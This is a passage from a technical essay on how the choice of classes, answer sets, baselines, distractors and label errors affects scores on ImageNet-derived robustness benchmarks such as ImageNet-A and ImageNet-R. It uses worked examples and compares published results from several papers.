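| ObjectNet | 113 of 313 | Whatever it shares with ImageNet-1K | One household object for a similar one |
| CNS-Bench's realism check | 100 | At random | Every kind found in ImageNet-1K |
| Hard ImageNet | 15 | Objects that models recognise by their surroundings | Right answers for the wrong reason |
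| CounterAnimal | 45 | Animals photographed against common and rare backgrounds | Similar species, as well as errors caused by the background |
| COVAR | 33 | GPT-4o, asked for a diverse list | Similar classes from outside the 33, because all 1,000 answers are allowed |

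## How does the choice of classes change the score?

COVAR limits its images to 33 classes but allows all 1,000 answers. A designer who wants to test models on part of a dataset has to decide which images to use and which answers to allow. Either decision can change a model's score even though the model stays the same.

### Restricting the answers

Call the class subset $S$, and let $z_k(x)$ be a model's logit for class $k$ on image $x$. Ordinary scoring takes the class with the highest logit among all 1,000. Restricted-output scoring takes the highest within $S$ and ignores the rest:

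$$\hat{y}_S(x) = \arg\max_{k \in S} z_k(x)$$

This can never lower accuracy on images whose true class $y$ is in $S$. The proof takes two lines:

1. If ordinary scoring gives the right answer, then $z_y(x) > z_k(x)$ for every other class $k$ among the 1,000.
2. Every class in $S$ is one of the 1,000, so $y$ also has the highest logit within $S$, and the answer is still right.

A wrong answer becomes right, raising accuracy, if every class with a higher logit than the true one is outside $S$. Suppose $S$ includes "Norwich terrier", "lynx" and "candle" but not "Norfolk terrier". The table gives invented logits for four photographs of Norwich terriers, with all other classes negligible.

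| Photograph | Norwich terrier | Norfolk terrier | Lynx | Candle | Answer from all 1,000 | Answer from $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Norwich terrier | Norwich terrier |
| Wet dog | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier |
| Dog in shadow | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Norfolk terrier | lynx |
| Dog behind a curtain | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | candle | candle |

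Accuracy rises from 25% to 50% because restricted scoring removes the error on the wet dog. For the dog in shadow, the model's first choice was the wrong breed, which is a minor error, but restricted scoring records "lynx", which is a serious one. The fault is real because the model ranked "lynx" above the true breed, but a tester who sees only the restricted answer would not know that the model's first choice was nearly right.

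The column of answers from all 1,000 classes also shows that the model can still predict a class after it is dropped from the test images. The model predicts a Norfolk terrier twice, though none of these photographs shows one. The tester also has to ignore that class's logit to rule out the answer.

Researchers differ on which classes a model may choose from. Taori and colleagues put chance performance on ImageNet-A at 0.5%, which implies that models choose among only its 200 classes. Janouskova and colleagues let models choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The same model would score at least as high on the same images with 200 choices as with 1,000, so accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable.

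The proof assumes that the logits stay fixed. It doesn't cover a network retrained on the smaller list of classes, such as one of the two networks used to filter ImageNet-A, or a language model whose prompt includes the list of possible answers.

### Why accuracy is usually higher on a subset

Three scores for the same model help to separate the causes. Let $a_{\text{all}}$ be its accuracy on images from all 1,000 classes, with all 1,000 answers allowed. Let $a_{\text{images}}$ be its accuracy on images from $S$ alone, still with all answers allowed, and let $a_{\text{both}}$ be its accuracy when the answers have to come from $S$ too. Then

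$$a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{images}} - a_{\text{all}})}_{\text{easier classes}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{images}})}_{\text{fewer wrong answers}}$$

Part of the change in score may come from the classes in $S$ being easier to recognise. This part can be negative, since the images would probably be harder than average if $S$ consisted of the 120 dog breeds. By the proof above, the part that comes from having fewer wrong answers can't be negative.

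Using fewer classes raises accuracy a great deal, even if nobody chooses them carefully. Suppose $S$ contains the true class and 199 others drawn at random from the remaining 999. Each wrong class then has about a 20% chance of being in $S$. If only one wrong class scored higher than the true one, the error has about an 80% chance of disappearing. If five did, the chance is about 33%, and if ten did, about 11%. A large rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a designer chose the classes well. A fairer test would compare the list with random lists of the same size.

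Using fewer classes also raises the chance level. A model that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes and 0.5% of the time with 200. The difference hardly matters for a model that gets 90% right, but it matters when models score close to zero. A score of 2% is 20 times the chance level with 1,000 classes and only four times the chance level with 200.

### Why the baseline has to match

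Because the class list affects accuracy, a robustness test needs to compare the shifted images with ordinary images of the same classes, scored in the same way. Without this subset-matched baseline, the test can't separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the class list.

On ImageNet-R, the choice of classes for the baseline can change the measured robustness gap by 16 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary images from the benchmark's 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56.0 points. On ordinary images from all 1,000 classes, Taori and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.13%, or an error rate of 23.9%. A tester who used that error rate as the baseline would get a gap of 40.0 points, and the network would look much more robust than it is.

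The two papers may have used different copies of the network. That would make little difference, since two other plain ResNet-50s in Taori and colleagues' table have accuracies of 75.98% and 76.14%.

The next table repeats the calculation for four more networks. ResNet-152 is a larger version of ResNet-50. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images. AugMix combines simple edits, such as shifting the picture, while DeepAugment passes the picture through a second network whose internal workings have been deliberately disturbed. The error rates on all 1,000 classes come from Taori and colleagues, and the other error rates come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

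| Network | Error, all 1,000 classes | Error, ImageNet-R's 200 classes | Error, ImageNet-R | Matched gap | Mismatched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5% | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 24.2% | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 | 29.0 |

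The wrong baseline shrinks every gap by 15 to 16 points but leaves the five networks in the same order. Taori and colleagues made a similar check on a larger scale by redrawing their main plots with accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set, and reported that the choice of axis did not skew their results.

The danger is greater when someone compares gaps from different sources. A network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment makes fewer errors on ImageNet-R than one trained with AugMix alone. But if one paper reported the mismatched gap for AugMix (36.4 points) and another reported the matched gap for both methods together (45.2), AugMix alone would seem to make the network more robust. Comparing ImageNet-R with a benchmark that covers all 1,000 classes has the same problem, unless each has its own matched baseline.

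### Effective robustness

Even a matched gap can mislead, because it also shrinks when a model gets worse on ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to fool it. It had the smallest gap in their main ImageNet-R comparison, 43.5 points, but also the highest error rate on the renditions, 68.6%. The gap was small because the network got 25.1% of the ordinary images wrong, about three times as many as the plain ResNet-50.

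Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that takes ordinary accuracy into account. They first looked at how standard models behave, meaning models trained only on ImageNet-1K without any special technique for robustness. Among these, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on shifted images well. They then asked whether a new model does better than this relationship predicts. If $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is a model's accuracy on ordinary images and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on shifted ones, its effective robustness is

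$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. To find it, the researchers fitted a straight line after rescaling both accuracies:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

The rescaling stretches the ends of the range, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. (Statisticians call this transformation the logit too, but here it applies to accuracies and not to a network's raw scores.)

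Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on shifted images, but its accuracy drops far more. Suppose the line for standard models had $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. A standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy would then be expected to get 59.5% on shifted images, and one with 90% would be expected to get 76.8%. The first model would therefore have an effective robustness of 15.5 points, and the second would have −0.8 points.

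$\beta$ is only valid for accuracies measured on the same classes as the accuracies used to fit it. Suppose a tester fitted this invented line to accuracies on 200 classes, then entered the ResNet-50's accuracy on all 1,000 (76.1%) instead of its accuracy on those 200 (92.1%). The expected accuracy on shifted images would drop from about 81% to 54%, which would overstate the network's robustness by 27 points.

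Taori and colleagues therefore built a separate baseline for each shift, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They also tested two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which sort objects into 30 and 24 broad groups. For the baselines on these two sets, they used the ordinary images from those groups.

Matching is harder when two datasets divide objects differently. The line explained 95% of the variation between standard models on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but only 83% on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues think this is likely because YTBB-Robust's categories don't align well with ImageNet's. The small size of the video sets, which they also mention, is a weaker explanation because ImageNet-Vid-Robust fits the line better with fewer than half as many images.

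A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted images than the model it came from. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

where $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the modified one. They argue that a useful technique should make both measures positive. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment passes this test. Its effective robustness is 10.2 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues' error rates put its relative robustness at 10.7. The adversarially trained network in the same comparison has a relative robustness of −4.7 points, despite its small gap.

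Changing the number of classes in training seems to affect accuracy more than effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 ImageNet classes and tested them all on the same 125. The networks differed in accuracy but not in effective robustness. Because the test classes were fixed, the experiment doesn't show how testing on a different 125 would change the results.

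### What happens when the wrong answers are harder?

Multiple-choice tests are a more direct way to study the effect of similar classes. A tester can change only the wrong answers, called distractors, and keep the photograph and the number of options the same.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* with models such as GPT-4o that accept images and answer in words. The group includes the researchers who had earlier searched ImageNet for problem classes. The team relabelled all 50 validation images in each of 625 ImageNet classes (31,250 images) and recorded every ImageNet class in each image.

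The 625 classes were chosen mainly to get reliable labels. The list leaves out most wild animals because earlier work, including some by the same researchers, had found closely related species extremely hard to label. It keeps animals that people can identify without expert knowledge, and also dog breeds. This avoids many doubtful labels, but about 120 of the classes (19%) are dog breeds, which leaves plenty of room for minor errors.

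For the multiple-choice test, the researchers took one image from each class and offered four options: the original ImageNet label and three distractors. In one version, they drew the distractors at random. In another, they used the confusion matrix of EVA-02, a conventional classifier and the most accurate model in the study, to find classes it tends to confuse with the labelled one. In a third, they used the classes whose names were closest in meaning to the original label according to BERT, a language model. None of the distractors was a correct label under the new annotations.

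The table gives accuracy against the original labels. The last column comes from a different task, in which the models received the same images and the full list of 1,000 class names.

| Model | Random distractors | Similar names | Confusion matrix | Drop from random to confusion matrix | All 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.62% | 95.86% | 90.66% | 8.96 points | 74.69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.34% | 93.13% | 85.80% | 13.54 points | 64.16% |
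| InternVL3.5 | 99.64% | 92.68% | 83.72% | 15.92 points | 63.68% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.28% | 88.59% | 79.93% | 19.35 points | 42.56% |

Kisel and colleagues summarise the effect as a drop in accuracy of 10 to 15%, meaning percentage points. A relative drop would be almost the same number, because every model started so close to 100%. The actual range is slightly wider, from 9.0 to 19.4 points. GPT-4o got 0.38% of the images wrong with random distractors and 9.34% wrong with confusable ones, about 25 times as many.

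This is good evidence that the similarity of the wrong answers by itself affects scores, because both versions use the same images and always give four options, so the chance level stays at 25%. Removing similar classes from a benchmark is the reverse change, so it should raise scores for the same reason.

Wrong labels do not explain the drop. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell by 18.1 points even on images that show a single class and have the correct original label. Repeating the test with the options in different orders and with new random distractors changed the results by only a few tenths of a point. The repeats don't capture the uncertainty from using only 625 images, but that uncertainty is about two points either way for a score of 90%, far smaller than the drops.

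For all four models, the confusion-matrix distractors were harder than those with similar names. Classes with similar names can look quite different. For "lens cap", BERT's nearest classes were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", none of which looks much like a lens cap. A designer who wants to remove the classes that models confuse would therefore do better to start from a confusion matrix than from a list of similar names. EVA-02's matrix may understate the effect, because Kisel and colleagues found that the multimodal models tend to fail on different images than conventional classifiers do.

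Accuracy fell further when the models had to choose from all 1,000 names, but this drop is harder to interpret because the instructions were much longer and the models sometimes gave answers that were not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision gave such answers for 168 of the 625 images, and each counted as wrong unless it matched a class name. Some of its drop to 42.56% therefore reflects trouble with the task's format.

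Easy distractors can also hide wrong labels. In the full set of 31,250 images, nearly 14% of the original labels did not describe anything in the picture. Yet with random distractors, the models chose the original label more than 99% of the time. When a label is wrong, all four options are wrong, and the models apparently pick whichever is closest to the image. If a photograph of a mink is labeled "weasel", that label is an easy choice over "teapot", "violin" and "bus". A benchmark with very dissimilar classes could produce similar agreement even if its labels were inaccurate.

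### Can a different subset change which model wins?

In principle, the choice of classes can change which classifier scores higher. In the earlier example with two terriers and a candle, dropping the Norfolk terrier put one of two equally accurate classifiers ten points ahead. If that classifier had started slightly behind, it would have overtaken the other.

The multiple-choice results show a milder effect, in which wrong answers that were too easy erased the ranking of the models rather than reversing it. With random distractors, the best and worst models were only 0.36 points apart, too little to rank them on 625 images. With distractors from the confusion matrix, the gap was 10.7 points, and the models came in the same order as when they chose from all 1,000 names.

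Kisel and colleagues report one reversal. Because they had left out most wild animals, they ran a separate test on four classes from the weasel family, using 159 images that an expert had relabelled. The table compares three models on the corrected labels.

| Model | 625 classes | Four weasel-family classes |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.04% | 80.50% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 87.12% | 91.82% |
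| GPT-4o | 82.36% | 84.28% |

EVA-02 leads on the 625 classes but comes last on the weasels. GPT-4o's lead over EVA-02 on the weasels is only six images and could easily be chance. SigLIP 2's lead is 18 images, which is less likely to be chance. GPT-4o's score on the 625 classes is about one point higher than it would otherwise be because answers outside the list were matched to the nearest class name.

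But the choice of classes can't be the whole explanation. When scored against ImageNet's original labels, EVA-02 beats SigLIP 2 on the same 159 images, 73.58% to 67.92%. SigLIP 2 leads only after the expert's corrections to the labels.

The reversal between SigLIP 2 and EVA-02 depends almost entirely on the black-footed ferret class, which Kisel and colleagues renamed "domestic ferret" because it contains so many pets. The published percentages imply that SigLIP 2 recognised 59 of the 65 ferrets and EVA-02 only 39, while EVA-02 did slightly better on the other three classes combined. SigLIP 2 matches images to class names, so it could use the new name. EVA-02 had learned the class from ImageNet's training images, many of which have the wrong label. A designer who left out the weasel family would remove the reversal, along with the evidence that EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes.

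## Are the errors that remain on ImageNet-A mostly serious?

For most models, the remaining errors are probably mostly serious. Peychev and colleagues, who drew up the map of superclasses, also ran 962 models on ImageNet-A and sorted their errors by cause. Even for the best models, they could attribute at most half of the errors to a milder cause, such as confusing two similar classes, compared with up to 85% on ordinary ImageNet images. But ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet in its photographs as well as its classes, and some of its labels are wrong, so the choice of classes can't fully explain this difference.

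### How the sorting works

The method puts each wrong prediction through a series of checks, starting with the most excusable cause, and stops at the first one that fits:

1. If the predicted class means the same as the labelled class or contains it, the prediction counts as correct. A model may call an African elephant a "tusker".
2. If the prediction names something else in the picture, such as the barn behind the ox, it also counts as correct. This check needs a list of the classes in each image, which earlier researchers had compiled for ImageNet.
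3. If the predicted class shares a superclass with the true one, the error is fine-grained.
4. If the picture shows something that has no ImageNet class, and the model chose a class that resembles it, the error is "out of vocabulary".
5. If Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had marked the image as an unusual example of its class, that explains the error.
6. If the predicted class often appears in photographs alongside a class that really is in the picture, the error counts as a spurious correlation. One photograph shows a ski mask and mountains but no skis, and a model answered "ski".

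Whatever is left is a "model failure", the most severe category.

The out-of-vocabulary check is the most elaborate. In one case, the label was "suit" and the model predicted "bicycle-built-for-two". The method used CLIP to find the ten training images most similar to the photograph. Four had labels in the same superclass as the prediction, which suggested that the photograph showed something of that kind. The method then collected related terms from WordNet and used CLIP to choose the best match, which was "safety bicycle", an ordinary bicycle. ImageNet has no such class, so the model had apparently predicted the closest available class for a bicycle in the photograph.

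For spurious correlations, Peychev and colleagues started from 6,622 ImageNet images identified in an earlier relabelling as showing more than one class. They kept the 1,019 pairs of classes that appeared together at least twice and did not share a superclass.

The method can understate the share of severe errors because it always picks the mildest explanation available. It can also overstate the share because it misses explanations that people would find. The panel had given a cause for all 378 of ViT-3B's real mistakes, but the method found none for 62 of them (16%). A "model failure" is therefore an error that the method couldn't explain, which is not quite the same as one that an ordinary person would never make. Some of the explained errors are also serious, such as answering "ski" when there are no skis, and a robustness benchmark should catch them.

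Peychev and colleagues skipped two of the checks on ImageNet-A. They had no record of which images were unusual examples, but this hardly matters, since such examples explain 2% or less of the errors on ImageNet. They also had no lists of everything in each photograph, and relied on the original reviewers to have kept only images of a single class. This could matter more, because any photograph with two classes that the reviewers missed can produce an apparent failure.

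### What the errors are

The table gives the highest share that each cause reaches in any model, except in the last row, which covers the best models. On ImageNet, the first two rows give shares of all errors, and the others give shares of the errors that remain after the first two checks.

| Cause | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | 8.5% | under 0.8% |
| Something else in the picture | 60% | not checked |
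| Similar classes (organisms only) | 88% | 47% |
| Object with no ImageNet class | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Unusual example of its class | 2% | not checked |
| Spurious correlation (artifacts only) | 15% | 6.2% |
| All of these together, best models | 85% | about half |

Overlap errors almost disappeared, with no model making more than 21 on the 7,500 images, and all of them involved organisms. This result follows almost directly from the list of classes, because the first check compares class names, not photographs. The check also defines overlap narrowly, as synonyms and classes that contain others. If a photograph of a lit jack-o'-lantern could also pass as "candle", only the second check would excuse that answer, and it was one of the two checks left out.

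Fine-grained errors fell but did not disappear, which is unsurprising because the class list includes three lizards and three butterflies. As a model's accuracy rises, fine-grained errors make up a steadily larger share of its errors, while their number first rises and then falls. A weak model might label an iguana as furniture, a better one as the wrong kind of lizard, and an even better one correctly. The errors on ImageNet-A therefore become milder on average as models improve, and the share of severe failures falls, as it does on ImageNet.

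Choosing classes can do little about out-of-vocabulary errors, because the object that misleads the model doesn't belong to any class that could be left out. These errors make up a slightly larger share of all errors on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet.

Half is a large share compared with ImageNet, where the checks leave about 15% of the best models' errors unexplained, or only 5% if the errors include predictions that name something else in the picture. It may still be low for a benchmark meant to collect egregious errors, though the share is higher for weaker models.

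### Which answers could the models give?

Peychev and colleagues don't say whether the models could answer with all 1,000 ImageNet classes or only with ImageNet-A's 200. The models probably had all 1,000, because the few overlap errors are hard to explain otherwise. "African elephant" is one of the 200 classes but "tusker" is not, so models limited to the 200 could not have answered "tusker", and it is hard to find another pair of animals among the 200 where one name covers the other. This is an inference from one pair of classes, and checking their code would settle the question.

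If it is right, 47% probably overstates the share of errors that would be fine-grained if models could choose only from the 200 classes. A model with more classes to choose from could call a Persian cat a Siamese cat, which is a fine-grained error on the superclass map. Limiting it to the 200 would rule out that error, because the Persian is the only domestic cat among them.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) took 100 random images from ImageNet-A and made heat maps of the areas that a ResNeXt-50 network relied on when it could choose from the longer list of answers. The network got only 6 right, and in about 70% of its errors the highlighted area missed the object altogether. That is good evidence of serious faults, since relying on the wrong part of the picture is worse than confusing two similar animals. But two of their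 examples are less clear. The network called a snake on stony ground a "stone wall" and a lynx on a wooden bridge a "park bench", and both answers come fairly close to describing what the animal is on. Neither is on ImageNet-A's list, so restricted-output scoring would have ruled them out. It would have kept their third example, a stingray that the network called a volcano with 88% confidence.

### Classes or photographs?

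The comparison with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of the choice of classes, because ImageNet-A also has a confidence limit and a cap on repeated confusions. Both would reduce fine-grained errors on any list of classes.

Models are also less accurate on ImageNet-A. Of the 962 models, 801 got less than 30% of it right, and many of those with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored close to zero. Fine-grained errors make up a smaller share when accuracy is low, so part of the drop from 88% to 47% may reflect harder images. The mix of classes explains little of the drop, at least at the coarsest level, since organisms are 38.5% of ImageNet-A's classes and 41% of ImageNet's.

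One set of figures does hold the kind of photograph constant. Volkov and colleagues took ordinary ImageNet images on which two very different models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and checked that answer against their corrected labels. It was wrong 4.7% of the time over all 1,000 classes, 2.6% for ImageNet-A's classes, and 3.0% for ImageNet-R's. For the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which were not chosen to avoid confusion, it was wrong 5.3% of the time.

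Two unrelated models are most likely to agree on a wrong answer when the correct class has a lookalike or a disputed definition, so these figures suggest that choosing classes by hand removes such cases. They don't show that the remaining errors are more serious, because an easier set of classes would also lower the rate, however serious its errors were.

A direct test would sort errors on ordinary validation images using ImageNet-A's 200 classes and several random lists of 200 classes. For each list, the tester would restrict the answers to that list, run the six checks, and compare models with similar accuracy. If ImageNet-A's list produced a clearly larger share of severe errors than nearly all the random ones, the choice of classes would explain the difference. A second round could apply ImageNet-A's filter to each list's images to see how much the filter adds, though few validation images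 would remain.

The first round would take little computing time. Peychev and colleagues needed six days on a single graphics card to collect the outputs of all 962 models on ImageNet, and at most another day to sort the errors. Once the logits are saved, a tester can rescore them for any list of classes without running the models again.

### Scores of models and people

In a table from Hendrycks and colleagues, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 2.17% on ImageNet-A and the much deeper ResNet-152 has 6.05%. The best model listed, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, gets 28.2%. (Li and colleagues give ResNet-50 exactly 0%. That is what a copy used in the filter should get, so the 2.17% presumably comes from a copy that somebody trained separately.)

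Larger networks and more training data soon raised these scores. Li and colleagues measured 38.1% for EfficientNet-B7, trained only on ImageNet, and they cite 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a bigger network trained with many extra images. Peychev and colleagues found that, across their 962 models, accuracy on ImageNet-A climbs quickly once a model passes 80% on ImageNet. The number of parameters seems to matter most.

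The definition of an egregious error refers to an ordinary person, so it helps to know how well people recognize these classes. Li and colleagues gave four volunteers three training photographs of each of the 200 classes to study, then tested them on 200 ordinary validation images with a pass mark of 90%. Two of the four failed, so people make a fair number of mistakes on ordinary photographs even with this careful choice of classes.

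The two volunteers who passed then labeled 600 harder images. The researchers had cropped ImageNet-A's photographs to remove most of the background and kept those that a ResNet-50 still got wrong. One volunteer got 79.5% right and the other 76.7%, while the best network in the study got 49.6% on the full set of 3,286 crops. So the networks made many errors that people avoid, but each volunteer still missed more than a fifth of the images. Cropping may have removed useful context, and the scores don't show whether the volunteers confused an agama with an iguana or made stranger mistakes. There were 47 images (7.8%) that both volunteers missed, and some of these may be mislabeled.

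### How many errors are the label's fault?

Labels are a concern in ImageNet itself. Volkov and colleagues relabelled its validation set as *ReImageNet* and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately.

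The share of images with multiple labels depends on which objects count as noticeable. Earlier relabelling projects put it between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their first instructions, which asked annotators to mark every object they could find. They dropped that rule after annotators began drawing boxes around objects a few dozen pixels wide.

The same researchers also estimated how many labels are wrong in test sets derived from ImageNet, without relabelling them. They again used the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree. When two models with different habits give the same answer and the label says something else, the label is under suspicion. Sometimes both models are wrong, however, so the estimate subtracts the rate at which that happens on ImageNet. If $n$ is the number of images on which they agree, $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ the share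 of these where the test set's label differs, and $\varepsilon_{\text{IN}}$ the share of shared answers that are wrong on ImageNet images of the same classes, the number of wrong labels is

$$N = (\varepsilon_{\text{test}} - \varepsilon_{\text{IN}}) \times n$$

On ImageNet-A the two models agreed on 3,541 images, and their answer contradicted the label on 14.8% of them, or about 524. At the ImageNet rate of 2.57%, shared mistakes would account for 91 of these, leaving 433 suspected wrong labels. The table repeats the calculation for the other test sets, including ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

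| Test set | Images with a shared answer | Label differs | Wrong on ImageNet, same classes | Estimated wrong labels | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |
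| CounterAnimal | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 | 2.2% |

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both use 200 classes picked for reliable labels, but they are at opposite ends of the table. The obvious difference is that ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers got wrong.

Volkov and colleagues call these numbers lower bounds, assuming that the two models behave the same way on ImageNet and on the derived sets. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A. Its photographs were selected because they mislead classifiers, so two models will probably share more mistakes on them than on ordinary photographs. If they shared mistakes on 10% of these images instead of 2.57%, the estimate would fall from 433 to about 170. But the method also ignores the 3,959 images on which the models disagree, and some of those are surely mislabeled.

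Direct checks of the labels have produced very different results. When Li and colleagues had ten volunteers crop ImageNet-A's photographs, they removed only 127 images (1.7%), either because the picture showed two classes or because the volunteers couldn't recognise the object. One picture labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and the "cucumber" in another was a pair of eyeshades. But the volunteers knew each label before they looked, and someone who has to find an agama in a picture of a lizard will usually accept that the lizard is an agama.

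Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one annotator label a sample of images without seeing the original labels. The estimated share of wrong labels was 10% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Two vision-language models used as judges found only 4.0% and missed most of the errors the annotator found. The annotator will have made mistakes too, but this procedure is much better suited to finding wrong labels than the volunteers' was.

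Ten percent is no higher than the 11.1% that Guo calculates for ImageNet's validation set from the *ReImageNet* labels. That is fairly low for a test set made of images that classifiers got wrong. By comparison, 61% of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all get wrong have a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, covers far more classes than ImageNet-A, but 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label.

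Guo also ran ImageNet-A's filter on the 10,000 validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Of the images that passed, 24.1% had a wrong label, whereas the trend from other filters predicts 60.4% for a filter that passes so few images. The rate seems to be lower because restricting the answers makes the filter discard more photographs without making wrong labels more common among the rest. If the web photographs behaved similarly, the graduate students' review then removed more than half of the remaining bad labels. That assumption is quite uncertain, because iNaturalist and Flickr labels may be better or worse than ImageNet's.

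How much this matters depends on the model. If a model gets nearly every image wrong, wrong labels can explain only a small share of its errors. The next table gives the largest share of a model's errors that could be caused by wrong labels, assuming its predictions never match a wrong label.

| Estimate of wrong labels in ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 (2.17% accuracy) | DeiT-base (28.2%) | EfficientNet-L2 (83.7%) |
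|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, images removed by Li and colleagues | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 4.0%, Guo's model judges | 4% | 6% | 25% |
| 5.8%, Volkov and colleagues | 6% | 8% | 35% |
| 10%, Guo's annotator | 10% | 14% | 61% |

Wrong labels are a minor problem for the two weaker models on any of these estimates, but they could explain anywhere from a tenth to well over half of EfficientNet-L2's errors. The top estimate ranges from 31% to 98% across the confidence interval for the annotator's figure. The true shares are lower than these estimates because a model's prediction sometimes matches a wrong label, especially when there are only 200 classes to choose from.

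This also affects how to read the half of the best models' errors that Peychev and colleagues couldn't explain. Their method took ImageNet-A's labels as correct. If a model correctly names the vehicle in the "ambulance" picture, and that vehicle looks nothing like an ambulance, the method will probably record a severe failure. Other wrong labels, such as "agama" on a picture of an iguana, lead it to record fine-grained errors, so subtracting one estimate from the other won't work. Somebody would have to relabel the images that the best models get wrong, of which there are only about 1,220 at 83.7% accuracy.

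## What is lost by leaving categories out, and what else could be done?

Even with perfect labels, ImageNet-A would not measure how well models recognise the 800 classes it leaves out. Critics can raise six objections to leaving classes out, and each has a reasonable reply. Several alternatives would keep all 1,000 classes.

### Confusing lookalikes can be the costly mistake

Designers drop near-identical classes because confusing them reveals little about a model, but some of these confusions are dangerous. A hiker who photographs a snake mostly needs to know whether it is the venomous one of two lookalikes. SnakeCLEF, a snake identification contest, scores this distinction. According to *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (2023), the 2023 contest covered 1,784 species and counted four kinds of confusion separately: harmless for harmless, harmless for venomous, venomous for harmless, and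 venomous for venomous. *CrypticBio* (2025) selects species because they look alike. One part takes a threatened species from each of seven groups, including birds, fungi and reptiles, and adds the species that resemble it.

A defender of ImageNet-A could reply that it is meant to find faults in general-purpose classifiers, and that a snake contest with specialist labels can test the distinctions it leaves out. That is fair as long as nobody cites a good ImageNet-A score as evidence that a model can tell a mamba from a green snake.

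### Rare and changed things are part of the shift

Rare classes can together affect a deployed model's accuracy noticeably, even though each one alone hardly does. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that roughly 20% of confirmed fungus observations, about 20,000, involve rare or poorly recorded species. A tester who dropped each of these species as unimportant would exclude about a fifth of confirmed observations.

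One reason to drop rare classes is that a handful of photographs can't give a reliable score for a class. The rarest species in SnakeCLEF 2023 had three observations, while the most common had 1,262. With three test images, accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even CrypticBio's test of threatened species leaves out those with fewer than 150 recorded observations.

A benchmark can pool rare classes to cover them without needing a reliable score for each one. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2021* (2025) describes a contest in which systems return a ranked list of species for each plant. A system's score is its average over the plants, where it earns 1 if the right species comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The organisers reported this score for all 638 test plants, then again for difficult species that people rarely photograph in the field. They chose those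 species by estimating how many field photographs existed across five sources, including Google and Bing image search.

Classes that have changed over time could also have a separate score. A tester could collect photos of iPods made before and after the redesign and compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. A drop in accuracy on the later iPods would measure the effect of the new design without affecting the score for egregious errors.

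### Does dropping "valley" hide a reliance on backgrounds?

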